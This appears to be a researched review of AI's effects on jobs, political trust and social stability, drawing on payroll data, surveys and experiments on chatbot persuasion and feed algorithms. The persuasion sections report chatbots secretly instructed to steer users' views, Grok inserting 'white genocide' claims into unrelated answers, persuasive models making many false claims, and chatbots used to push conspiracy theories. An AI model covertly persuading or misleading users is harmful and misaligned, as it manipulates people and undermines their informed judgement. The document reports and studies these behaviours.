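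The interviews took place in October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so they record fears from before most people had used a chatbot. Knotz compared people at a single point in time, and supporters of populist parties may simply be gloomier about their jobs. Encouragingly for governments, graduates who felt vulnerable also wanted more generous unemployment benefits and similar protection, and people with those views were less likely to support the populist right, which narrowed the gap.

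### Forecasts of unrest and records of fallen states

Studies of a single technology cover a few years and one kind of response. Peter Turchin, whose theory of frustrated elites Bales uses, has tried to predict instability from the condition of a whole society. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, he warned that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and Western Europe. He pointed to stagnating wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, too many graduates with advanced degrees, and rising public debt. He also noted that violence in the United States had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak might be due around 2020.

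Turchin's model combines these pressures in a political stress index:

stress = hardship among ordinary people × competition within the elite × weakness of state finances

Because the three factors are multiplied, they reinforce one another. If all three double, stress rises eightfold, but if one stays close to zero, the others add little stress. AI could raise all three by increasing competition within the elite, lowering wages and shrinking the income that governments tax.

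In 2020 Turchin and Andrey Korotayev published a retrospective assessment of the forecast. Using an international archive of political events, they found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply during the decade in the United States, Britain and several other large Western European countries. The forecast was right, and Turchin had made it publicly in advance, which is rare in this field. But it was a single forecast of whether unrest would rise or fall, and a random guess would have had an even chance of being right. The decade also began just after a severe financial crisis, which gave other observers reasons to expect unrest. A correct forecast of more riots doesn't show that competition within the elite caused them, and it isn't evidence about collapse, which did not happen in any of these countries.

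In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp studies the causes of collapse using two databases, the Seshat Global History Databank and Mortality of States, which cover hundreds of regimes and empires that fell. He argues that corrupt elites captured these states and their resources, and that the resulting inequality left the states too fragile to survive shocks. He also argues that more democratic societies are more resilient and last longer. In a related 2023 study, Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues analysed the lifespans of premodern states the way insurers analyse human lifespans. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off.

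Kemp's explanation is plausible, and it supports the concern that AI could do lasting damage by concentrating wealth and power, but it is hard to prove from lists of fallen states. Many very unequal states lasted for centuries, so inequality alone is not enough to cause collapse, and ancient records show only roughly who owned what. The end of a state may also mean only that a neighbour conquered the capital or a new dynasty took over, while most farmers carried on as before. Kemp thinks people were generally healthier before large states appeared, so he would not count every fallen empire as a loss.

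### What carries over to AI

The Swing riots are the closest precedent for a sudden loss of work, and even they came 44 years after Meikle invented his threshing machine. Caprettini and Voth note that more recent technologies, such as those that replaced telephone operators, affected small groups fairly gradually. They suggest this is one reason technological unemployment has so rarely led to unrest. If AI displaced a large part of the workforce within a few years, the calm of the past century would be weak evidence that unrest would remain rare.

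The range of jobs a technology can do may matter as much as how fast it spreads. A farm labourer near Manchester could leave for a cotton mill because a threshing machine could not do the work there. A bookkeeper who loses work to AI may find that the same system can do the work of a paralegal, a translator or an insurance clerk. The people who most needed to change occupation would then find it hardest. On the other hand, office workers tend to live in cities with many kinds of employer and, unlike farm labourers in 1830, they often have savings.

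It is less clear how educated workers would protest. The labourers of 1830, who could not vote and had no effective unions, rioted. Swedish industrial workers, who had unions, went on strike. Voters in modern Europe changed parties. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that people use the most effective peaceful means available and turn to violence when they have none. If so, a society that keeps its elections and unions working could automate a great deal without riots. The risk of violence would grow if AI also took away those peaceful means, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

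Unemployment insurance, public pensions and health care also protect people today far better than the Poor Laws did. None of these studies shows how well such systems would cope with mass displacement of workers, because governments built the systems for recessions in which most people kept working and paying taxes.

England kept a functioning government and continued to grow richer after the Swing riots, as did Sweden after its strikes and the countries of Western Europe after adopting robots. This is good evidence that societies usually survive this kind of disruption, but it cannot exclude a small risk of collapse. With 30 such episodes, each with a 1 in 100 chance of ending in collapse, there would still be a 74% chance of seeing none.

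## Employment records, politics and opinion since 2022

Generative AI came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists have about four years of records on how it has affected work. Up to late 2026, those records show no mass displacement of workers. They do show that young people are finding fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

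### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. The study sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure and compared how employment in each fifth had changed since ChatGPT's release.

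Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). This shortfall is still growing, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

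Firms created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. This fits Bales's worry about the loss of junior professional jobs, but few jobs are involved so far. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would be at most about 1.2% of the jobs in the sample.

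Several details suggest that AI is at least partly responsible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly get help with their own work. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not in the second. It also fell most in the states where people use Claude most.

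The gap could have other causes. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, technology firms cut back after the pandemic, and remote work may have made juniors harder to train. The gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for interest rates, and it shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms or allow for remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much more of the pattern.

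Allowing for education changes the estimate more. Young people's employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the gap falls to 9 points after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation. It is unclear which figure is better, because allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect if AI mostly replaces knowledge that people learn at college, but rightly removes a rival explanation if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared.

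Occupations exposed to AI also did unusually well early in the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The reversal of the earlier rise accounts for about 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17.

The ADP figures may not hold for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They differ on schools, hospitals and public offices, partly because the Census Bureau changed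 how it weights the survey. Young people who could not get jobs at large firms may also have found them at small firms, which ADP's records largely miss.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI has caused. They add that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to technical choices. The decline in entry-level office work looks real, but 19% is probably too high an estimate for the economy as a whole.

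### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

High exposure does not mean that an employer uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces about AI use in late 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. Through Statistics Denmark, they linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

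Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how pay had changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who did not. They compared changes in pay rather than levels because people whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users, and had earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. They found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. Daily users showed no effect either, and 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not changed their earnings.

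Employers who encouraged chatbots did not cut staff or hire fewer people than other employers. Denmark has also had a fall in young workers' employment in several exposed occupations, and their share of jobs across the 11 occupations dropped by about 0.6 percentage points from roughly 8%. But the fall was much the same whether or not a workplace had taken up chatbots. The estimates rule out an extra drop of more than a third of a point at the 43% of workplaces that encouraged them, so adoption could explain at most

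0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

of the decline, or less than a quarter of it.

The work itself did change, as some people took on new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written, and 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew by 12 percentage points more than the earnings of other employed Danes, although chatbots may appeal to people who are already changing jobs. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model, new work of this kind makes over-automation less severe.

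### Why both studies can be right

Both studies found fewer young people in exposed occupations. They differ on whether AI explains this, largely because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, while Humlum and Vestergaard compare employers within the same occupation.

Suppose every law firm in a city hears that AI will soon draft contracts and stops hiring juniors, whether or not it has bought the software. Comparing occupations would show a fall in legal jobs, but comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't would miss it, because both groups stopped hiring. The same would happen if clients began drafting their own contracts with a chatbot, since a law firm can lose that work without using AI itself.

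Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that hiring freezes in anticipation of AI would push their estimates towards zero. They think other indirect effects are small, partly because 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their earnings. That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because the survey covered only people with jobs in one of the 11 occupations and left out people who had not been hired.

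However, a general slowdown in office hiring unrelated to AI would produce the same two results. The Danish findings also cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, not the AI agents that firms have begun to use since. Timing cannot explain the whole difference, though, because the gap in the ADP sample was already large in 2024. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American office jobs, but by much less than 19%.

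### Unemployment and labour's share of income

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has found a similar split between hiring and employment. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, its head, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), wrote in October that there was so far "no apparent impact on the job market". But she cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10% in occupations highly exposed to AI, while demand for people who can use AI had grown. Demand for new staff can fall well before employment does. If a firm normally replaces a tenth of its staff every year and cuts its hiring by 10%, it shrinks by only 1% in the first year.

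American unemployment is low and has been falling. These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published in December:

| Measure | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment rate of graduates aged 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| People in work | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| People in work or looking for it | 171.5 million | 170.5 million |
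| The same, as a share of everyone aged 16 and over | 62.5% | 61.8% |

US unemployment fell to 4% in November because people left the labour force, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. If the labour force had stayed as large as it was a year earlier and the extra million people were looking for work, unemployment would be 4.6%.

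But there is little sign that AI drove those people out. Only 328,000 Americans had given up looking for work because they believed there were no jobs for them. The share of people in the labour force has hardly changed since January, so most of the drop happened within about two months. Displacement by AI would probably be more gradual. Unemployment also fell among graduates, whose jobs tend to be the most exposed to AI.

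The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of business output at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) instead measures pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, and gives a figure of 49.6%.

Most of the decline in workers' share of income came long before generative AI. Their share of business income peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve dated the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but it could have done so without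 displacing any workers, for example if companies that sell chips and computing power made very large profits.

Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while inflation-adjusted hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7%. This resembles the slow wage growth of the early Industrial Revolution, but one year is far too short to show a similar pause in wage growth. Georgieva warns that AI could reduce labour income further and erode the tax base, which would raise Turchin's stress index.

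These figures do not show the layoff trap, whose clearest sign would be mass layoffs together with falling profits. International Business Times reports that profits have reached a record share of income, and there have been no mass layoffs across the economy. The records are consistent with a milder outcome, in which owners gain faster than workers and most people keep their jobs.

### What parliaments discuss

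Radical-right parties have not campaigned against AI, at least in parliament, although Anelli and colleagues found that voters exposed to industrial robots moved towards the radical right. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to find the speeches about AI and work and to classify what each speaker wanted done.

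The subject is growing but still minor, and even in 2026 it came up in fewer than 1% of speeches. When speakers proposed a response, it was usually to speed AI up:

| Response | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Investment and help with adopting AI | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income | 2.3% |

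Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly described AI as an opportunity, as did the radical right. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally but still leaned towards adoption. Greens were more worried and split evenly between regulation and investment. Only the radical left mainly wanted restrictions. Opposition parties talked about threats more than governing parties did, whatever their ideology.

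Radical-right parties could still gain votes from AI without criticising it. Workers who lose income or standing may be drawn to a party by its position on immigration or its hostility to the elite, and the robot studies suggest that something like this happened before. Speeches are therefore a poor guide to whether AI is changing votes. They show only that the radical left is the only large party family that has made AI's effect on jobs a main line of attack.

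Parliaments have hardly begun to discuss compensation in connection with AI, which is more worrying for stability. In the repression model of Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, redistribution is the peaceful way to keep displaced workers from revolting. The reason may be partly harmless, since many of these countries already have unemployment insurance and politicians have little cause to debate payments for job losses that have not happened. But most legislatures also take up a problem only after it arrives, and that delay would matter a great deal if AI displaced people much faster than earlier machines did.

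### Fear of AI and distrust of politics

Even if parliaments agreed on a basic income, it might not prevent a political backlash, because people want more from work than pay. Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?*. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at the AI company Google DeepMind, which also supported the survey.

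He sorted workers by what they mainly valued in their jobs. A third valued the work for its own sake, 26% the money, 23% the company of other people and 17% status. These proportions hardly varied with income or between office and manual work. Most people said they would leave their job if they were guaranteed their full salary for life, but a fifth would stay even if they were offered 120% of it.

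Workers who mainly valued the money were the most negative about AI's political effects overall and the most eager to tear down existing institutions. But among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, pessimism about politics and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose most steeply in those who worked for purpose, companionship or status. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary after large job losses but might not make up for everything people had lost. If that is right, the payments in the economic models would protect living standards better than they would protect stability.

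The survey cannot show that fear of AI makes people distrust politics, because distrust could instead cause the fear. A person who already believes the system is rigged has good reason to expect that others will get the gains from AI. Jacobs raises the same problem with another of his results. People who saw AI as a greater threat to their job would accept a lower guaranteed income, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. The threat may have made them value the job less, or pessimists may both fear AI and ask for less. Experiments that randomly vary people's expectations about AI's effect on jobs can separate these explanations.

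Stated attitudes are also weak evidence of what people will do. Telling a survey that the system is rigged takes a few seconds, while joining a strike can cost a week's pay. Many people who give that answer keep voting for the same party. The hypothetical offers have a similar weakness, since no respondent actually had to choose between a job and a lifelong income.

### What economists expect

Many prominent economists think the calm in the employment records may not last. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, published an open letter saying that institutions "must act now". According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it by then, including 16 Nobel laureates and Yoshua Bengio. Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too.

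The four-sentence letter says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It mentions large-scale job displacement as a risk and big gains in living standards as an opportunity. It asks leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people, but it doesn't propose a particular tax, law or benefit. That probably helped to attract signatures from people who would disagree about specific policies.

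This warning is consistent with the lab's finding that AI has not caused widespread displacement, since the letter is about the next decade and the payroll records cover the last four years. The letter is good evidence that serious economists consider massive disruption possible, but readers can infer little from it about how likely those economists think it is, because it gives no probabilities and people who sign an open letter are not a representative sample of their profession.

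Individual forecasts differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two from 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Daron Acemoglu predicted that it would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Georgieva's estimate that AI could raise economic growth by about half a percentage point a year is several times larger than Acemoglu's, but it also implies gradual change. American unemployment, at 4.0%, is far below Amodei's range, though his forecast runs until 2030.

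## Experiments on persuasion, news feeds and trust in democracy

In Jacobs's survey, people who feared for jobs in their industry also tended to believe that the political system was rigged, but the survey could not show whether the fear had caused the distrust. Randomised experiments can show causation, and researchers have used them to test the effects of chatbots that argue about politics and of changes to how social media feeds rank posts.

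### Fear for jobs and faith in democracy

In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) first analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most respondents saw AI as replacing human labour rather than creating work. Those who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and less politically active on questions of technology, even after the researchers controlled for respondents' politics, social background and attitudes to technology.

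The researchers then ran experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants received a scenario in which AI either replaces workers or creates jobs. Those given the replacement scenario reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments. An earlier version of the paper relied on a single experiment with 400 Americans, so the finding has held up in a larger sample and a second country.

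Fear of job losses can therefore cause distrust, although distrust may also cause fear. LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) stresses that AI has had only a limited effect on jobs so far, so expectations alone were enough to lower trust. But the experiments compared the two scenarios only with each other, so part of the gap may come from good news raising trust.

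Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, started from a different puzzle. Many people expect AI to destroy jobs, yet parties do not fight elections over it. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some of them read a statement by a fictitious politician about automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The statements changed these shares as follows:

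| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no clear change |

The pessimistic speech made people want more from politicians but did not make them more willing to act. Among those willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced speeches also shifted support towards the balanced one, so Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces polarisation. The effects on policy views had disappeared when they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later.

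One team found that talk of job losses damages trust in democracy, and the other found that it hardly polarises people. These findings are mostly compatible, because citizens can all lose faith in their institutions without disagreeing with one another more than before.

Two studies conflict somewhat on political engagement. Granulo and colleagues found that people who read about AI replacing workers were less willing to engage than people who read about it creating jobs. In the other study, the optimistic speech reduced willingness to sign and the pessimistic one did not, so the pessimistic message, if anything, left people more willing to act. This is probably because the pessimistic politician also promised to protect workers. People may stay willing to act on a threat when they are offered a remedy, rather than seeing it as inevitable and politics as pointless. Granulo and colleagues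 similarly suggest telling people that democratic choices can still shape AI's future.

If that is right, job fears would first lead people to withdraw from politics rather than revolt. That is less alarming than riots, but it weakens one of the peaceful means of correction that a stable society needs. Battiston and colleagues also worry that voters who want a response and see none may stop taking part.

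The calm may also depend on political parties staying out of the debate over AI. In the survey behind *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents expected a range of economic harms from AI and 33.5% thought it would complement workers, while the rest were sceptical or unsure. The first group favoured taxing and regulating AI, and the second preferred helping workers adapt. A party could try to organise either group.

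### One conversation with a chatbot

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published two large studies of chatbots that try to change people's political views. In the *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about two to three points on a 0-to-100 scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai compare the effect with that of political advertising, which on a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

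The effects were larger in contests where people had weaker loyalties, reaching double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to ten points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the persuasion did not depend on secrecy.

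*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models in more than 91,000 conversations. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

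Models were more persuasive when they presented facts, or at least statements that sounded like facts. The most persuasive instruction told the model to present a lot of information, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving a model personal information about the user added less than one point, although people often worry that AI will sway voters by tailoring arguments to each of them.

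When the chatbots made more claims, they also made more false ones. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction shifted opinions by an average of 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

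The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making the models more persuasive, rather than the cause of their persuasiveness. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Another kind of training made models more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same. A developer can probably build a chatbot that is both honest and persuasive, so the danger lies in developers or campaigns that don't care whether its claims are true.

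*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments with 6,923 people, which also repeated the main result with newer models. They found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that the persuader had made things up. AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. It lost its lead over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed. Its advantage seems to come mostly from the volume of claims, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

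The same researchers went back to their participants after five to ten months, the longest follow-up so far. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is consistent with no effect.

Changing people's opinions is also different from changing what they do. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 British adults talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. Compared with a chat about something neutral, talking to a chatbot that argued for a real petition raised the share of people who signed it under their own name by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures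 came mainly from people who were already sympathetic.

That second group matters more for unrest, because a riot depends on people who are already angry deciding to turn up, and an organiser gains little by slightly softening opponents' views. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so these results provide little evidence on whether a chatbot could get anyone to join a riot.

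### Persuasion in ordinary use

All those participants were paid to have a political conversation. Few people would do so by choice, so a company that wanted to influence its users might prefer to insert its opinions into conversations about other subjects. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok did this clumsily when it began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and sinus treatments.

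Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler form of persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally, while the others used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of the ordinary chatbot's users had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

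| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's views are spread. A shift of 0.36 SD would move someone in the middle of the range of opinion past about 14% of other people, and a shift of 0.034 SD would move them past just over 1%. The one-point change in the hypothetical vote is too small to distinguish from zero.

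Velez and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a lack of opportunity. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but the share still reached only 60%. Lack of opportunity cannot be the whole explanation, because a passing remark is also much weaker than a sustained argument. If the entire effect came from that 60%, it was about 0.06 SD per person, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

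Before the main experiment in the same study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly told to take a favourable view with some of them. That shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. Hidden bias works better when the user raises the subject, as people do without being paid when they ask a chatbot which candidate has the better tax plan.

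An organisation that openly uses AI to persuade people can damage its own reputation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. When the campaign planned to use a chatbot instead of a human, people rated the contact nearly 0.6 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale and rated the organisation about half a point lower. Their stated willingness to take part did not change.

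Losing trust could discourage parties from using chatbots in campaigns. If parties use them anyway, the practice could do harm by lowering voters' trust in political organisations, whether or not a chatbot ever changed anyone's mind. The experiment measured reactions to a short description of the practice, so it doesn't show whether people would get used to it.

### Changing the news feed

Feed algorithms, which rank posts partly by predicting what each user will respond to, are one of the oldest forms of AI in mass use. Unlike a persuasive chatbot, a feed shows political arguments to people who never asked for them. In the best-known experiments on feeds, run around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one for thousands of users over three months. The results, published in 2023, showed that these users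 spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, show that many readers went too far in concluding from the earlier evidence that feed algorithms are politically harmless.

A chronological feed removes helpful posts as well as hostile ones, so the effects may cancel out. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) varied only users' exposure to hostile posts. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party and support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and flagged posts that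 expressed at least four. For a week the extension moved flagged posts far down some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds.

The researchers measured affective polarisation, or dislike of the other side's supporters, by asking participants how warmly they felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. Given the sample size, the true effects could range from close to zero to about twice these estimates. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry while scrolling, and people who saw more felt angrier, but these differences had disappeared by the end of the study.

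In the other experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023 to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no effect.

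Gauthier and colleagues explain this asymmetry by whom people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Those users would still see the activists' posts after switching to the chronological feed. The same thing may have happened on Facebook before 2020. This explanation is persuasive but not certain, because only about 1,200 participants had started with the chronological feed. They had chosen it themselves and may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

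A move towards conservative or liberal policies is not in itself instability. X's algorithm had no effect in either direction on affective polarisation, the measure closest to instability. Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on affective polarisation, but they changed the feed more selectively than switching X's algorithm on or off does. The evidence therefore suggests that a feed can make people more hostile if it promotes hostile posts, but that any such effect of X's feed in 2023 was too small to detect in seven weeks.

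### AI as a source of calm

The features that make a chatbot persuasive can also help it correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This was surprising because psychologists had often assumed that such beliefs meet emotional needs and that facts hardly affect them. But a chatbot can answer the exact piece of evidence that a believer finds convincing, which few friends or relatives could do.

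The result has held up well. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 SD across nine trials. This is one of the larger effects in the literature on AI and political beliefs, and points towards more stability. Conspiracy theories about vaccines or stolen elections are among the false beliefs that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen feared would weaken a society's response to a disaster.

The same method can also spread false beliefs, and researchers have used chatbots to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. Whether AI calms or inflames a society then depends largely on the instructions that companies and governments give it, and people seem unable to tell true claims from false ones by listening to the argument. This makes concentration of power a concern as well as information. If most citizens check rumours with the same two or three chatbots, the firms that run them could correct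 false beliefs across a whole country or spread their own errors to everyone at once.

It may be easier to get people into a conversation with a chatbot that corrects false claims than with one that spreads propaganda, because people seldom ask to hear a campaign's case but do ask chatbots whether something is true. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that social media users already bring AI into public political debates. But the people who most need correcting may be the least likely to ask, or may choose a chatbot that agrees with them.

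Piccardi and colleagues' experiment suggests another calming use. Moving hostile posts down the feed did not measurably reduce the time people spent on X or how often they shared posts, so a platform might do this without losing much money. Ranking posts this way would also give the platform the power to decide which political anger counts as undemocratic, and a government facing justified protests could find that power very useful.

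### From individuals to a society

These effects can't simply be multiplied by the number of users and weeks, because effects fade and repeated messages tend to lose their force. A week of extra hostile posts made people 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and multiplying that by 52 weeks would give an impossible drop of about 130 degrees. If 80% of an effect survives each week, as the one-month results for chatbots roughly imply, weekly doses can never add up to more than five times the first one, or about 12 degrees. Nobody has measured how fast the effect of a hostile feed fades, so the real limit could be much lower or higher.

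It is also a mistake to dismiss an effect because it is small. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), Philine Widmer, one of Gauthier's co-authors, calls the effects small but adds that they emerged after just seven weeks, whereas people have used such feeds for years.

The number of voters a campaign reaches matters as much as how strongly it influences each one. Suppose 5% of voters agree to an open conversation with a campaign's chatbot, and each conversation shifts the voter's opinion by 0.36 SD. Average opinion then moves by 0.018 SD. Stealth persuasion moved each person by only 0.034 SD, but a company that used it on every voter would move the average nearly twice as far, without needing anyone to volunteer. Velez and colleagues are right that stealth persuasion is weak, but on their figures, using it on every voter would move average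 opinion as much as open conversations with about one voter in ten.

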